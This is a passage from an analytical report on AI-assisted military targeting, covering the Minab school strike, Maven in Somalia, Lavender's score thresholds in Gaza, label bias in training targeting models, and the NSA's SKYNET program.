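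The evidence points first to an old record. The school building had once stood inside an Iranian naval compound. An Amnesty International analysis, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), found that a wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Post's review of satellite images dated the wall to 2015 and found separate entrances soon afterwards, and Google Earth showed an outdoor play area by 2017. Yet the building was still on a US target list. One person familiar with the strike said it was listed as a factory.

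An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, that tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target and asked why it had ignored the analyst. If the tool and the database were not connected, the people who revalidated the school may never have seen the analyst's note. Phoenix had a similar gap, because staff had never copied thousands of names from local blacklists into the national file.

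Repeated revalidation could also make a bad entry look better supported. If each reviewer relied on the previous classification, the later approvals added no evidence, just as a single informant's second and third reports added none to the first.

Commanders had another chance to catch the mistake because the military's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), The New Arab's summary of CNN's reporting. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the alerts. Cohen reported in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The alerts concerned the age of the intelligence and were separate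 from the analyst's note about the school.

KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* describes preliminary findings that Central Command created the strike's coordinates from outdated information. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarizes a Semafor report in which former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed human error.

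The best-supported explanation is that the database entry was years out of date and people approved the strike without checking it. None of these accounts describes a model mistaking the school for a military building. A former senior defense official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, and he cautioned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved.

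This does not fully clear the software. Maven may have ranked the school highly or passed along its coordinates without showing how old the information was. The campaign's speed, which Maven made possible, may also have left less time for checking. O'Connor notes that some media reports blamed an over-reliance on AI, but that phrase doesn't identify anything the software did. An investigator would need the record of what Maven displayed about the site and who approved it as a target to settle the question.

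That record was still not public in late November. The military had finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, commanders had not ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. An officer from outside Central Command had submitted an investigation in April. Cohen's sources thought the review and the investigation could have gone ahead together, while a US official said the investigation was meant to replace the review. The Pentagon has not released the findings of the preliminary investigation or the April one, so most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting their own agencies.

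Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would be true with or without a model. The comparison with Phoenix is uncomfortable because anyone with a recent satellite image of Minab could have seen a wall and a playground, whereas an adviser in the Mekong Delta often had no way to find out whether a dead man had been a cadre.

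### Somalia before and after Maven

One bad strike cannot show whether Maven makes mistakes more or less common. In November 2026 Airwars and the Intercept published Shabibi's attempt to answer that question for Somalia. The US military introduced Maven's computer vision there in December 2017, according to Manson's book. The analysis compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes from the two years before that date and the two years after. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from them.

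| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher average number of deaths per strike.

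The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from roughly 9 of 64 to roughly 32 of 153, could easily be chance. If the true rate had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four.

A more serious problem is that the United States changed its rules in the same period. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017. This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Even without Maven, looser rules would be expected to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, which is the pattern in the table.

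The comparison is harder still because the new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period combines strikes under the old and new rules. If monthly figures showed that strikes and deaths jumped in the spring of 2017 and stayed level after December, the rules would be the likelier cause. A second jump after December would be some evidence that Maven contributed. Phoenix's February 1969 figures have a similar problem, since stricter criteria began just as two campaigns were ending.

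The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise. Its main conclusion is only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The numbers support that conclusion, but they could not have revealed a moderate improvement. The table would look the same if the new rules alone would have led to 100 deaths and better detection had cut that number to 79.

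A stronger study would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not know. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When reporters asked about the case two years later, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars (2026).

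## How demand for targets lowers a model's threshold

For a given scoring model and population, the threshold determines how many names are on the list. An officer who orders a certain number of names is therefore also choosing a threshold, even without mentioning one. A Phoenix office that was short of its quota had to find its weaker cases one at a time, whereas lowering a model's threshold once can add thousands of names.

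### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are members of an armed group. The model's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) within each group, with a mean of 0 for non-members, a mean of 2.5 for members, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. This is a fairly good model, since a randomly chosen member will score higher than a randomly chosen non-member about 96 percent of the time.

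| Threshold | Members listed | Non-members listed | Names on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,200 | 1,300 | 7,500 | 82% |
| 2.5 | 10,000 | 6,100 | 16,100 | 62% |
| 2 | 13,800 | 22,300 | 36,100 | 38% |

Marginal precision is the share of members among the names added when the threshold is lowered. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.5 adds 8,600 names, of which 45 percent are members. Lowering it from 2.5 to 2 adds 20,000 names, of which only 19 percent are members. Each step finds about 3,800 more members, but the first adds 4,800 non-members and the second adds 16,200. Very few non-members have high scores, but non-members outnumber members 49 to 1, so the number flagged rises quickly as the threshold moves down toward their average score.

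The names at the very bottom of the list are weaker still. For a person with score *s*, the odds of being a member are

(20,000 / 980,000) × *e*^(2.5*s* − 3.125).

That makes someone who scores exactly 3 about 62 percent likely to be a member, and someone who scores exactly 2 only 12 percent likely. A commander who sets the threshold at 2 accepts seven or eight non-members for each member among those who score exactly 2.

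Average precision hides this because the strong cases at the top stay in the average. It can also go out of date. In the example, a threshold of 3.3 gives a list of 4,700 names with 90 percent precision. An army could test that list, approve the model on the strength of the result, and then lower the threshold to 2. It would have nearly eight times as many names and a test result that no longer applied to them. The 90 percent that Israeli intelligence staff reported for Lavender has this weakness, since the published account does not give the threshold they used for their sample. (The example's longest list happens to be close to Lavender's 37,000 names, but that says nothing about Lavender's precision.)

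A steady quota can lower the threshold without anyone deciding to lower it. Suppose the army demands 5,000 new names every month and takes the people with the highest remaining scores, while the group recruits nobody. In the first month, 89 percent of the people named are members. In the next three months, the figure falls to 62, 41 and 29 percent. The average over all four months is still 55 percent, almost twice the fourth month's figure.

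### What officers said about Gaza

The intelligence officers who told Yuval Abraham about Lavender described similar pressure. In his article, available as the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a senior officer called B. said that superiors constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us". On days when nobody's rating was high enough to authorize a strike, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold."

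When the number of attacks fell, another officer, without being ordered to, added about 1,200 targets to a system that tracked people to their homes. He told Abraham that this made sense to him at the time but seemed a serious decision in retrospect, and that people at high levels did not make such decisions.

Of the officers quoted, only B. says that the army lowered the threshold to fill a gap. Ynetnews reports a similar complaint about pressure for more targets, but it comes from the Guardian's version of the same interviews. There is better evidence that an adjustable threshold existed. In the 2023 Tel Aviv talk, Unit 8200's head of data science also said that "we rank the results and determine the threshold".

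The officers also disagree about timing. Wide use of Lavender's lists supposedly began about two weeks into the war, but one officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said the list of people to track grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later. The testimony is therefore weak evidence of how long any lower threshold applied or how many people died because of it.

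The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. Its official description of the tools (IDF, 2024), updated in October 2026, repeats that an analyst must examine every target independently. It adds that an authorized intelligence officer must then approve the target, that a commander decides whether to strike, and that the procedures forbid approving strikes by category. These are rules, whereas the officers described what people did under pressure in the first weeks of a war. The statement does not include the number of names analysts rejected or the time they spent on each.

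Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. It also cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who describe the tools as only a very preliminary part of the process. If they are right, a low threshold would mean more work for analysts but not necessarily more wrongful strikes.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) raise a different challenge, drawing on a Washington Post investigation. They think the reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the reviewers were less careless than B. said, but the responsibility would fall on whoever chose those confidence levels, which work much like a threshold.

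### Wider definitions and shorter checks

A change of policy caused the largest increase in demand for targets. In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, a "human target" was a senior operative whom the army could kill at home, and the list held a few dozen names. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing qualified, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to software to find them.

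Widening the definition of a member can also make a list look more accurate. Suppose a quarter of the 22,300 non-members on the example's longest list are police officers and civil defense workers, and the army decides to count them as members. The names on the list stay the same, but recorded precision rises from 38 to 54 percent. B. described something close to this. He said the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine began to list civil defense workers and police, who helped Hamas govern but posed little danger to soldiers.

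A longer list also leaves less time for each name. One person spending half an hour on each of 37,000 people would need 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work. At 20 seconds each, the same person would finish in about 206 hours. B. said he spent 20 seconds checking for a man's voice, and he thought he added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

The check could catch a woman the system had listed by mistake, but not a man. B. said the most common error arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check would miss this.

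A lack of time may not fully explain why the checks were so short. B. said he did dozens a day, and even 100 checks of 20 seconds each take just over half an hour. He may have had plenty of other work, but another officer told Abraham that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that the army was willing to accept the machine's margin of error. By that account, the checks were short because the army chose not to spend more effort on junior militants.

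### Counting targets by the day

Staff in the Israeli targeting directorate also had a reason to produce more targets. In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, one of them compares the work to a factory's and says "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". This is the closest known parallel to Phoenix's quotas and Colombia's rewards for kills, though the speaker does not mention a quota or say what happened to staff who produced too few targets.

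+972 Magazine also collected figures for Israel's campaigns in Gaza, and Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) gives the Pentagon's total for Iran. The daily averages in the table are the totals divided by the number of days.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
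| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| Gaza, to November 10, 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |
| Iran, 2026, US strikes | 13,000 | 38 | 342 |

Officers who had served in the earlier campaigns said the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it struck at about three times the earlier pace and had still not run out after nearly two months. Better software may have found real targets that analysts had missed, but the army had also begun to bomb the homes of junior militants, which greatly enlarged the supply. It is impossible to tell from the totals how much either contributed. The Washington Post's investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, also reports an argument that automation made it easier to produce many targets quickly, including low-level militants.

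American officials also talk about targets per day. In an extract from Katrina Manson's book on Maven, relayed by Hvylya, officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credit computer vision with raising the daily number from under 100 to 1,000, and language models with raising it to 5,000. The last figure must be a capacity, because US forces did not come near it in Iran. They struck just over 1,000 targets on the first day, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that the pace after three weeks was between 300 and 500 a day (cited in Al-Monitor 2026).

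The best-known measure of Maven's productivity also leaves out accuracy. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. In a 12-hour shift, 20 people could give each of 1,000 targets about 14 minutes of one person's time, or each of 5,000 targets less than three minutes. CSIS maintains that the system can speed up decisions without a loss of rigor, but it supports this only by describing how the software works and gives no error rates. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer tool that would shorten the process further.

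Maven's classified usage rose by 89 percent from one month to the next during the Iran campaign, according to Breaking Defense. By September it had more than 100,000 users, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Palantir claims that the user base doubled every six months for more than two years, according to CSIS. A company that markets its product on growth and speed has a reason to make approvals quick. This incentive is weaker than a payment for each target, which none of these accounts describes.

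They also don't describe an American quota. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* reports that the US military did announce a running total, which passed 5,000 targets struck in the first ten days. A number that commanders announce as a sign of success can work like a quota if their staff expect it to keep rising. To find out whether this one did, an investigator would need to know whether the standard of evidence changed on days that produced few targets.

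### Whether reviewers catch the weaker names

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in May 2026 that he wanted "the best human-machine team possible", in which the machine processes data quickly and a person supplies context and catches errors. Careful reviewers could in principle make up for a low threshold, but to restore the longest list in the worked example to 82 percent precision, they would have to reject about 19,300 of its 22,300 non-members without rejecting any members.

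Kahn and colleagues tested how often people overrule a machine in a military task. They showed a series of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of each aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer. They were told the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested. They compared the results with those of 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022.

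In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent, according to the researchers' statistical model. Even these rates appear to include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI, so bad advice probably overturned a higher share of correct answers.

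The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and interprets this as distrust of algorithms. That interpretation is doubtful because the figure may include people who agreed with the AI. The researchers counted someone as following advice only if he changed his answer, and the number of trials (516 for the cadets) is close to the number expected if they had included everyone who received AI advice in the easier rounds. A cadet who was right from the start and agreed with the AI would then have counted as rejecting its advice.

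The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but military training may not be the cause. The two groups took the test three years apart, and 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the public sample. The cadets also knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds, although their error rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for both.

The cadets responded more to what they had heard about the adviser's testing than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told the adviser was thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as sensible, and it is if the description is true. But when an army tells its officers that a model is 90 percent accurate, it gives them a reason to check less, and they still have that reason after someone lowers the threshold.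 A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which the paper cites, found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The experiment probably understates deference in targeting. The cadets committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, and the picture usually showed whether they or the advice was right. An officer reviewing a list of suspected militants starts from the machine's answer and has no picture that shows whether someone is a militant. The cadets were also not under pressure to find more hostile aircraft. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Abraham's sources described this when they said the army in effect asked them to treat Lavender's decisions as orders.

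### Whether a fixed threshold would resist the pressure

Defenders of these systems can reply that a model is better protected from a quota than a district office was, because it has no career to advance and so no reason to raise a farmer's score to please a superior. Its operators can also fix the threshold in advance and log every change, so lowering it to meet a demand for more names leaves a record. Phoenix offices left no such record when they gave a dead man a title. An army expanding its list can also use the ranking to find the weakest names and send them to its best analysts.

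People under stress can also be worse judges than a machine. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew disregarded the system and shot the plane down. B. made a similar argument for Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

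This is a good argument about the scores, but a quota can work without changing them. It puts pressure on the people who decide what to do with the scores, and those people have careers and superiors. If B. is right, officers attacked at a lower threshold on some days, which did not require any change in Lavender's ratings. A model also cannot object, as Phoenix's reviewers did when they rejected a third or more of the names sent from the field. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

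Central control makes a change easier to trace but also much larger. An overeager Phoenix officer could distort the records of one district. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 2 adds 20,000 people at once. The officer who added 1,200 names to the tracking system acted alone and added them in one day.

Fixing the threshold would stop anyone from lowering it, and a log of thresholds would help an auditor, but a score's meaning can still change when engineers retrain the model or connect new sources of data, or when commanders revise the definition of a member. Suppose a new version of the example's model raises every non-member's score by 0.5 and leaves members' scores alone. With the threshold still at 2.5, the log would show no change, but the number of non-members on the list would rise from 6,100 to 22,300.

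## Training a model on labels nobody has checked

Anyone who retrains a targeting model has to choose the labels it learns from, and in a war most of those labels come from earlier arrests, strikes and informants' reports. The Phoenix database, NPIASS-II, is a useful thought experiment because its records on more than 70,000 people seem like enough to train a classifier, a model that sorts cases into groups. Some of the mistakes such a classifier would learn are easy to fix, and others nearly impossible.

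### What a model would learn from the Phoenix file

To learn what distinguishes members from other people, a model needs examples of both, but everyone in NPIASS-II is a suspect. The file records releases, but these are poor evidence of innocence because some prisoners had served their terms, and Cooper wrote that others got out through bribery or influence. Douglass does not describe any group whom the authorities had investigated and cleared.

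An engineer could instead train the model to predict which suspects the program would kill, capture or induce to defect, and the model would appear very accurate. A rule based only on whether someone had a biographical or a neutralization record would be right about 98 percent of the time. But it would be useless for finding anyone, because a neutralization record did not exist until the person was no longer at large. Engineers call this problem leakage, which means that the data used to predict an event includes information from after it.

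Deleting the obvious fields, such as the prison or the force that made the capture, would not remove all the leakage. By a rough calculation from Douglass's tables, about 85 percent of the neutralized people with no recorded age were dead, compared with 31 percent of all those neutralized, so a model would learn to predict death from a blank age.

The conversion of missing answers to "No" would leak the same information through the "confirmed" field, and the leak would be harder to notice because a "No" looks like a real answer. Statisticians call such values missing not at random, because their absence depends on the outcome. Douglass found a way to detect fields like this. He trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to tell real records from randomly scrambled ones, and measured which attributes it tended to use together. It grouped "confirmed" with the paperwork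 in dossiers, not with facts about the suspects or what happened to them. An engineer who saw this could give unanswered questions a separate code instead of "No".

The labels are a harder problem because they depend on whom the program reached. Women made up about 43 percent of the captives, 14 percent of the suspects at large and 7 percent of the dead. A model trained on captives would give women much higher scores than one trained on the dead, and the real membership might not resemble either group. Douglass had a similar problem with rank. Most of those neutralized were low-level, but he could not tell whether low-level members were overrepresented without knowing the makeup of the whole movement.

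### Learning from positive and unlabeled cases

Armies often have a list of people they believe to be members and a much larger population they have not labeled. Researchers call learning from such data positive-unlabeled learning. The simplest approach treats everyone without a label as a non-member. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) notes that this introduces a systematic bias, because some of the unlabeled people are members too.

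*PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) sets out the usual correction, which rests on two assumptions. Everyone with a label must really be a member, and the labeled members must be a random draw from all members, so that each had the same chance *c* of getting a label. If *x* stands for a person's recorded features, then

P(labeled | *x*) = *c* · P(member | *x*).

Engineers can estimate the left side from the data and divide it by *c*. If an army has identified 5,000 of a group's 20,000 members, *c* is 25 percent, and someone whose features give a 10 percent chance of being labeled has a 40 percent chance of being a member. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so the ranking of people is correct even when nobody knows *c*.

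Denunciation breaks both assumptions. Informants know some members much better than others, so the chance that a member gets a label varies with his features. Call it *e*(*x*). Informants also name people who are not members, with a chance *d*(*x*). The relation becomes

P(labeled | *x*) = *e*(*x*) · P(member | *x*) + *d*(*x*) · (1 − P(member | *x*)).

The table applies this to a hypothetical market town, where the police have many informants, and to some remote hamlets, where they have few.

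| | Market town | Remote hamlets |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are members | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that informants name a member | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that informants name a non-member | 1% | 0% |
| Share of people labeled | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of labeled people who are members | 45% | 100% |

A model trained on these labels would score townspeople more than three times as high as people in the hamlets, although membership is five times as common in the hamlets. Members are so rare in the town that even a false-naming rate of 1 percent means most of the labeled people there are innocent.

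### Outcomes known only for people the authorities acted on

The police usually never found out whether a man they left alone was a cadre. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for labels that exist only because of an earlier decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court can see whether a defendant it released came back for trial or committed another crime, but not what a defendant it jailed would have done. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) compares this to a long-known problem in medicine, where doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already seem ill. Evaluating a diagnostic model only on those patients can give a badly wrong estimate of how it would perform on everyone else.

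*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a simple model accepts only cases with a certain feature, and all the accepted cases turn out to be positive. If engineers train the model only on those cases, the best fit is always the most extreme setting they allow, because the data contain no rejected cases that could count against that setting.

Targeting is worse than bail in one respect, because the label for a man killed in a strike depends on somebody's judgment about who he was, while a court can observe whether a released defendant appears. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is a closer comparison. It deals with patients whose neurological recovery doctors had to predict. For some patients, the treatment decision meant that nobody would ever know whether they could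 have recovered, so the researchers used experts' estimates and evaluated those patients separately from the ones with known outcomes. An army could likewise report one precision figure for people whose membership it had established independently and another for people whose membership an analyst had inferred.

### Random and systematic errors

A defender of machine learning could answer that individual informants have always made mistakes, and that a model trained on thousands of reports averages them out. This is correct if the mistakes are random. Suppose staff miss a share *m* of members and wrongly record a share *q* of non-members, and that both shares are the same for everyone. Then

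P(recorded as a member | *x*) = *q* + (1 − *m* − *q*) · P(member | *x*).

If *m* and *q* add up to less than 1, people who are more likely to be members are also more likely to have the label, so with enough data the model will rank people correctly.

The argument fails when *q* differs from one kind of person to another. In two hypothetical districts, 5 percent of adults are members and the police record all of them. The police also wrongly record 1 percent of non-members as members in one district and 4 percent in the other, where an informant has a feud. Recorded membership is then 6.0 percent in the first district and 8.8 percent in the second. With records on 500 adults from each, the margin of error on that gap is about 3.2 percentage points, and a cautious analyst would not rely on it. With 50,000 from each, the margin falls to 0.3 points, and the gap looks certain even though the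 true membership rates are the same.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) derives an exact formula for how AI-generated labels distort a comparison between two groups. If the labeling errors are unrelated to the outcome, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by 1 − FDR − FOR, where FDR is the share of positive labels that are wrong and FOR is the share of negative labels that are wrong. The measured difference then usually has the right sign but is too small. If the errors are related to the outcome, the formula has two more terms, which can shift the result in either direction. In the paper's example, a language model labeled LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It tended to miss postings that mentioned remote work only in the middle or at the end of a long description. Those jobs also paid more, so the errors distorted the pay comparison.

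### How default labels flatter a system

The most damaging systematic error is to record people as members because they are dead. Suppose an army kills 1,000 people, of whom 600 are members. Staff correctly record those 600 as members, but they also record 95 percent of the other 400, or 380 people, because nobody proves otherwise. Recorded precision is then 98 percent, although only 60 percent of the dead were members.

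If *p* is the true precision and *d* is the share of non-members whom staff record as members, then

recorded precision = *p* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

This equation has the same form as the one for the staff who checked Lavender's names. When *d* is 95 percent, recorded precision barely changes when true precision does. If true precision fell from 60 to 30 percent, the recorded figure would fall only from 98 to 96.5 percent, and a commander watching it would see little reason to worry. Someone choosing between systems with true precisions of 60 and 80 percent would see recorded figures of 98 and 99 percent.

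Working backwards from the recorded figure is possible, but only if someone knows *d* very accurately.

| Non-members recorded as members | True precision if recorded precision is 98% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 97% | 33% |

### The NSA's search for couriers

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides leaked by Edward Snowden, describes an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders among about 55 million phones in Pakistan, using records of where each phone traveled and how its owner made calls. The analysts had only seven positive labels, which were phones they associated with known couriers. They held back one of these at a time, trained a random forest to tell the other six from randomly chosen Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the one they had held back. They assumed that the randomly chosen phones did not belong to targets.

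The analysts then added labels by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier", collecting the mobile numbers in those reports and keeping the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. The third column below shows how many false alarms the stated rates would produce across all 55 million phones.

| Training data | False alarm rate when the model misses half the couriers | False alarms among 55 million phones | Top 500 phones already under surveillance |
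|---|---|---|---|
| Known couriers | 0.18% | about 99,000 | 5 |
| Known couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | about 4,400 | 21 |

Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019) gives a higher figure, about 15,000 people wrongly flagged, because it applies the 0.008 percent to Pakistan's whole population of nearly 200 million. The analysts searched 55 million phones, so 4,400 is the better estimate. Even with 4,400 wrongly flagged, if Pakistan had 100 couriers, the list would contain 50 of them and 4,400 other people, a precision of about 1 percent.

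Treating random phones as non-targets probably did little harm, since couriers were so rare that hardly any would turn up in a random sample. The seven known phones are a bigger weakness. They belonged to people the NSA had already found, and couriers who had escaped notice may have behaved differently. Seven cases are also too few to measure a miss rate. Finding three or four of the seven is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent.

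The added labels may have made matters worse. A number in a report about a courier could belong to his cousin, and the analysts had chosen the numbers partly because they showed the kind of travel that the model used as evidence. The false alarm rate fell sharply, but by one measure the couriers ranked slightly lower on the list.

The slides cite the 21 phones already under surveillance as a sign of being "on the right track". A random list of 500 would have contained fewer than one on average, so the model clearly did better than chance. But this test measures agreement with earlier suspicions, and people under surveillance evidently were not all al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, noted that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

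Critics have concentrated on the highest-scoring phone that had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore, which probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. The slides list him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. The press freedom group CPJ (2015) objected that treating ordinary newsgathering as evidence of terrorism could have a chilling effect on the media.

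The Intercept also found that Zaidan apparently had a watch-list number already, so his high score seemed to confirm an existing suspicion rather than create a new one. If the watch-list entry was wrong, the analysts were presenting a false positive as a success. The national security blog emptywheel pointed out that intelligence agencies do not have to account properly for the unidentified men whom American drones kill, so a mistake of this kind could go undetected even after a strike.

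SKYNET can also be read more favorably, as an experiment in finding leads. Cutting 55 million phones to about 4,400 while keeping half the couriers would make couriers thousands of times more common on the list than in the population, which is valuable if the next step is an investigation. Chatham House concludes that the model was not effective in its own right but showed that seemingly harmless data could have predictive value. The slides describe the results as preliminary and do not mention any strikes. The Intercept quotes former NSA director Michael Hayden as saying "we kill people based on metadata", but his remark does not show that anyone died because of a SKYNET score.

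### Israel's database of named fighters

Israel has had far more labels. In 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that a classified military intelligence database listed 47,653 Palestinians whom the army considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Intelligence sources said the names came from the groups' own internal documents, which the journalists could not verify. As of May 2025, the database recorded 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead.

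If the documents are genuine, these labels are much better than the ones Phoenix gave the dead, because they come from the organization itself and do not depend on how a person died. Sources told +972 that a specific piece of intelligence supported each death listed as certain. The army publicly claimed much higher numbers, which rose and fell.

| Date | Militants reported killed | Who gave the figure |
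|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 7,860 | Military assessment for the government |
| February 2024 | 13,000, then 12,000 a week later | Military |
| August 2024 | 17,000 | Military |
| October 2024 | 14,000 "with high probability" | Military |
| November 2024 | "close to 20,000" | Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu |
| January 2025 | 20,000 | Outgoing military chief Herzi Halevi |
| May 2025 | 8,900 | Classified database |

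Intelligence sources traced some of the higher numbers to an older database at the army's Southern Command, which contained an estimate of about 17,000 deaths but no list of names. An official security source confirmed that early figures relied largely on commanders' reports of how many terrorists they had killed. One intelligence source who had accompanied troops told +972 Magazine that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". Moyar's witnesses described a similar practice in Vietnam.

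There was also pressure to produce high numbers. Three sources said the commander of Unit 8200 sent his staff a daily graph of militants killed and presented it as a measure of success. In Rafah, a battalion recorded about 100 people it had killed as terrorists, but one of its officers testified that all except two had been unarmed. The army said one division had killed 200 "terrorists", but the newspaper Haaretz found that only 10 could be verified as Hamas operatives. Some of the unarmed or unverified people may still have been Hamas members, so neither case gives an error rate, but both suggest that soldiers often labeled the people they killed as terrorists by default.

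The investigation's headline figure also has a labeling problem. It comes from dividing the 8,900 recorded militants by the 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had counted and treating everyone else as a civilian. The NSA took the same shortcut with random phones, but it matters more here because militants were not rare among the dead. The sources said the database left out fighters who couldn't be identified by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. If it captured only half of all militant deaths, 17,800 militants had died and the civilian share was 66 percent. For Netanyahu's 2024 claim of roughly one civilian death per militant death to be right, the database would have to have missed two-thirds of militant deaths. Recent studies suggest that total deaths were also substantially undercounted, which could push the civilian share back up.

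The army confirmed that the database exists and, in its first response to the journalists, did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, it said it wanted to rephrase its answer and called the figures incorrect, without supplying others. The Forward's opinion article *There’s a shocking new report on civilian deaths in Gaza* also questioned the 83 percent figure. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* later reported that at least half of the Gazans killed in the preceding nine months were probably combatants. That period began with the October 2025 ceasefire, so both figures could be right.

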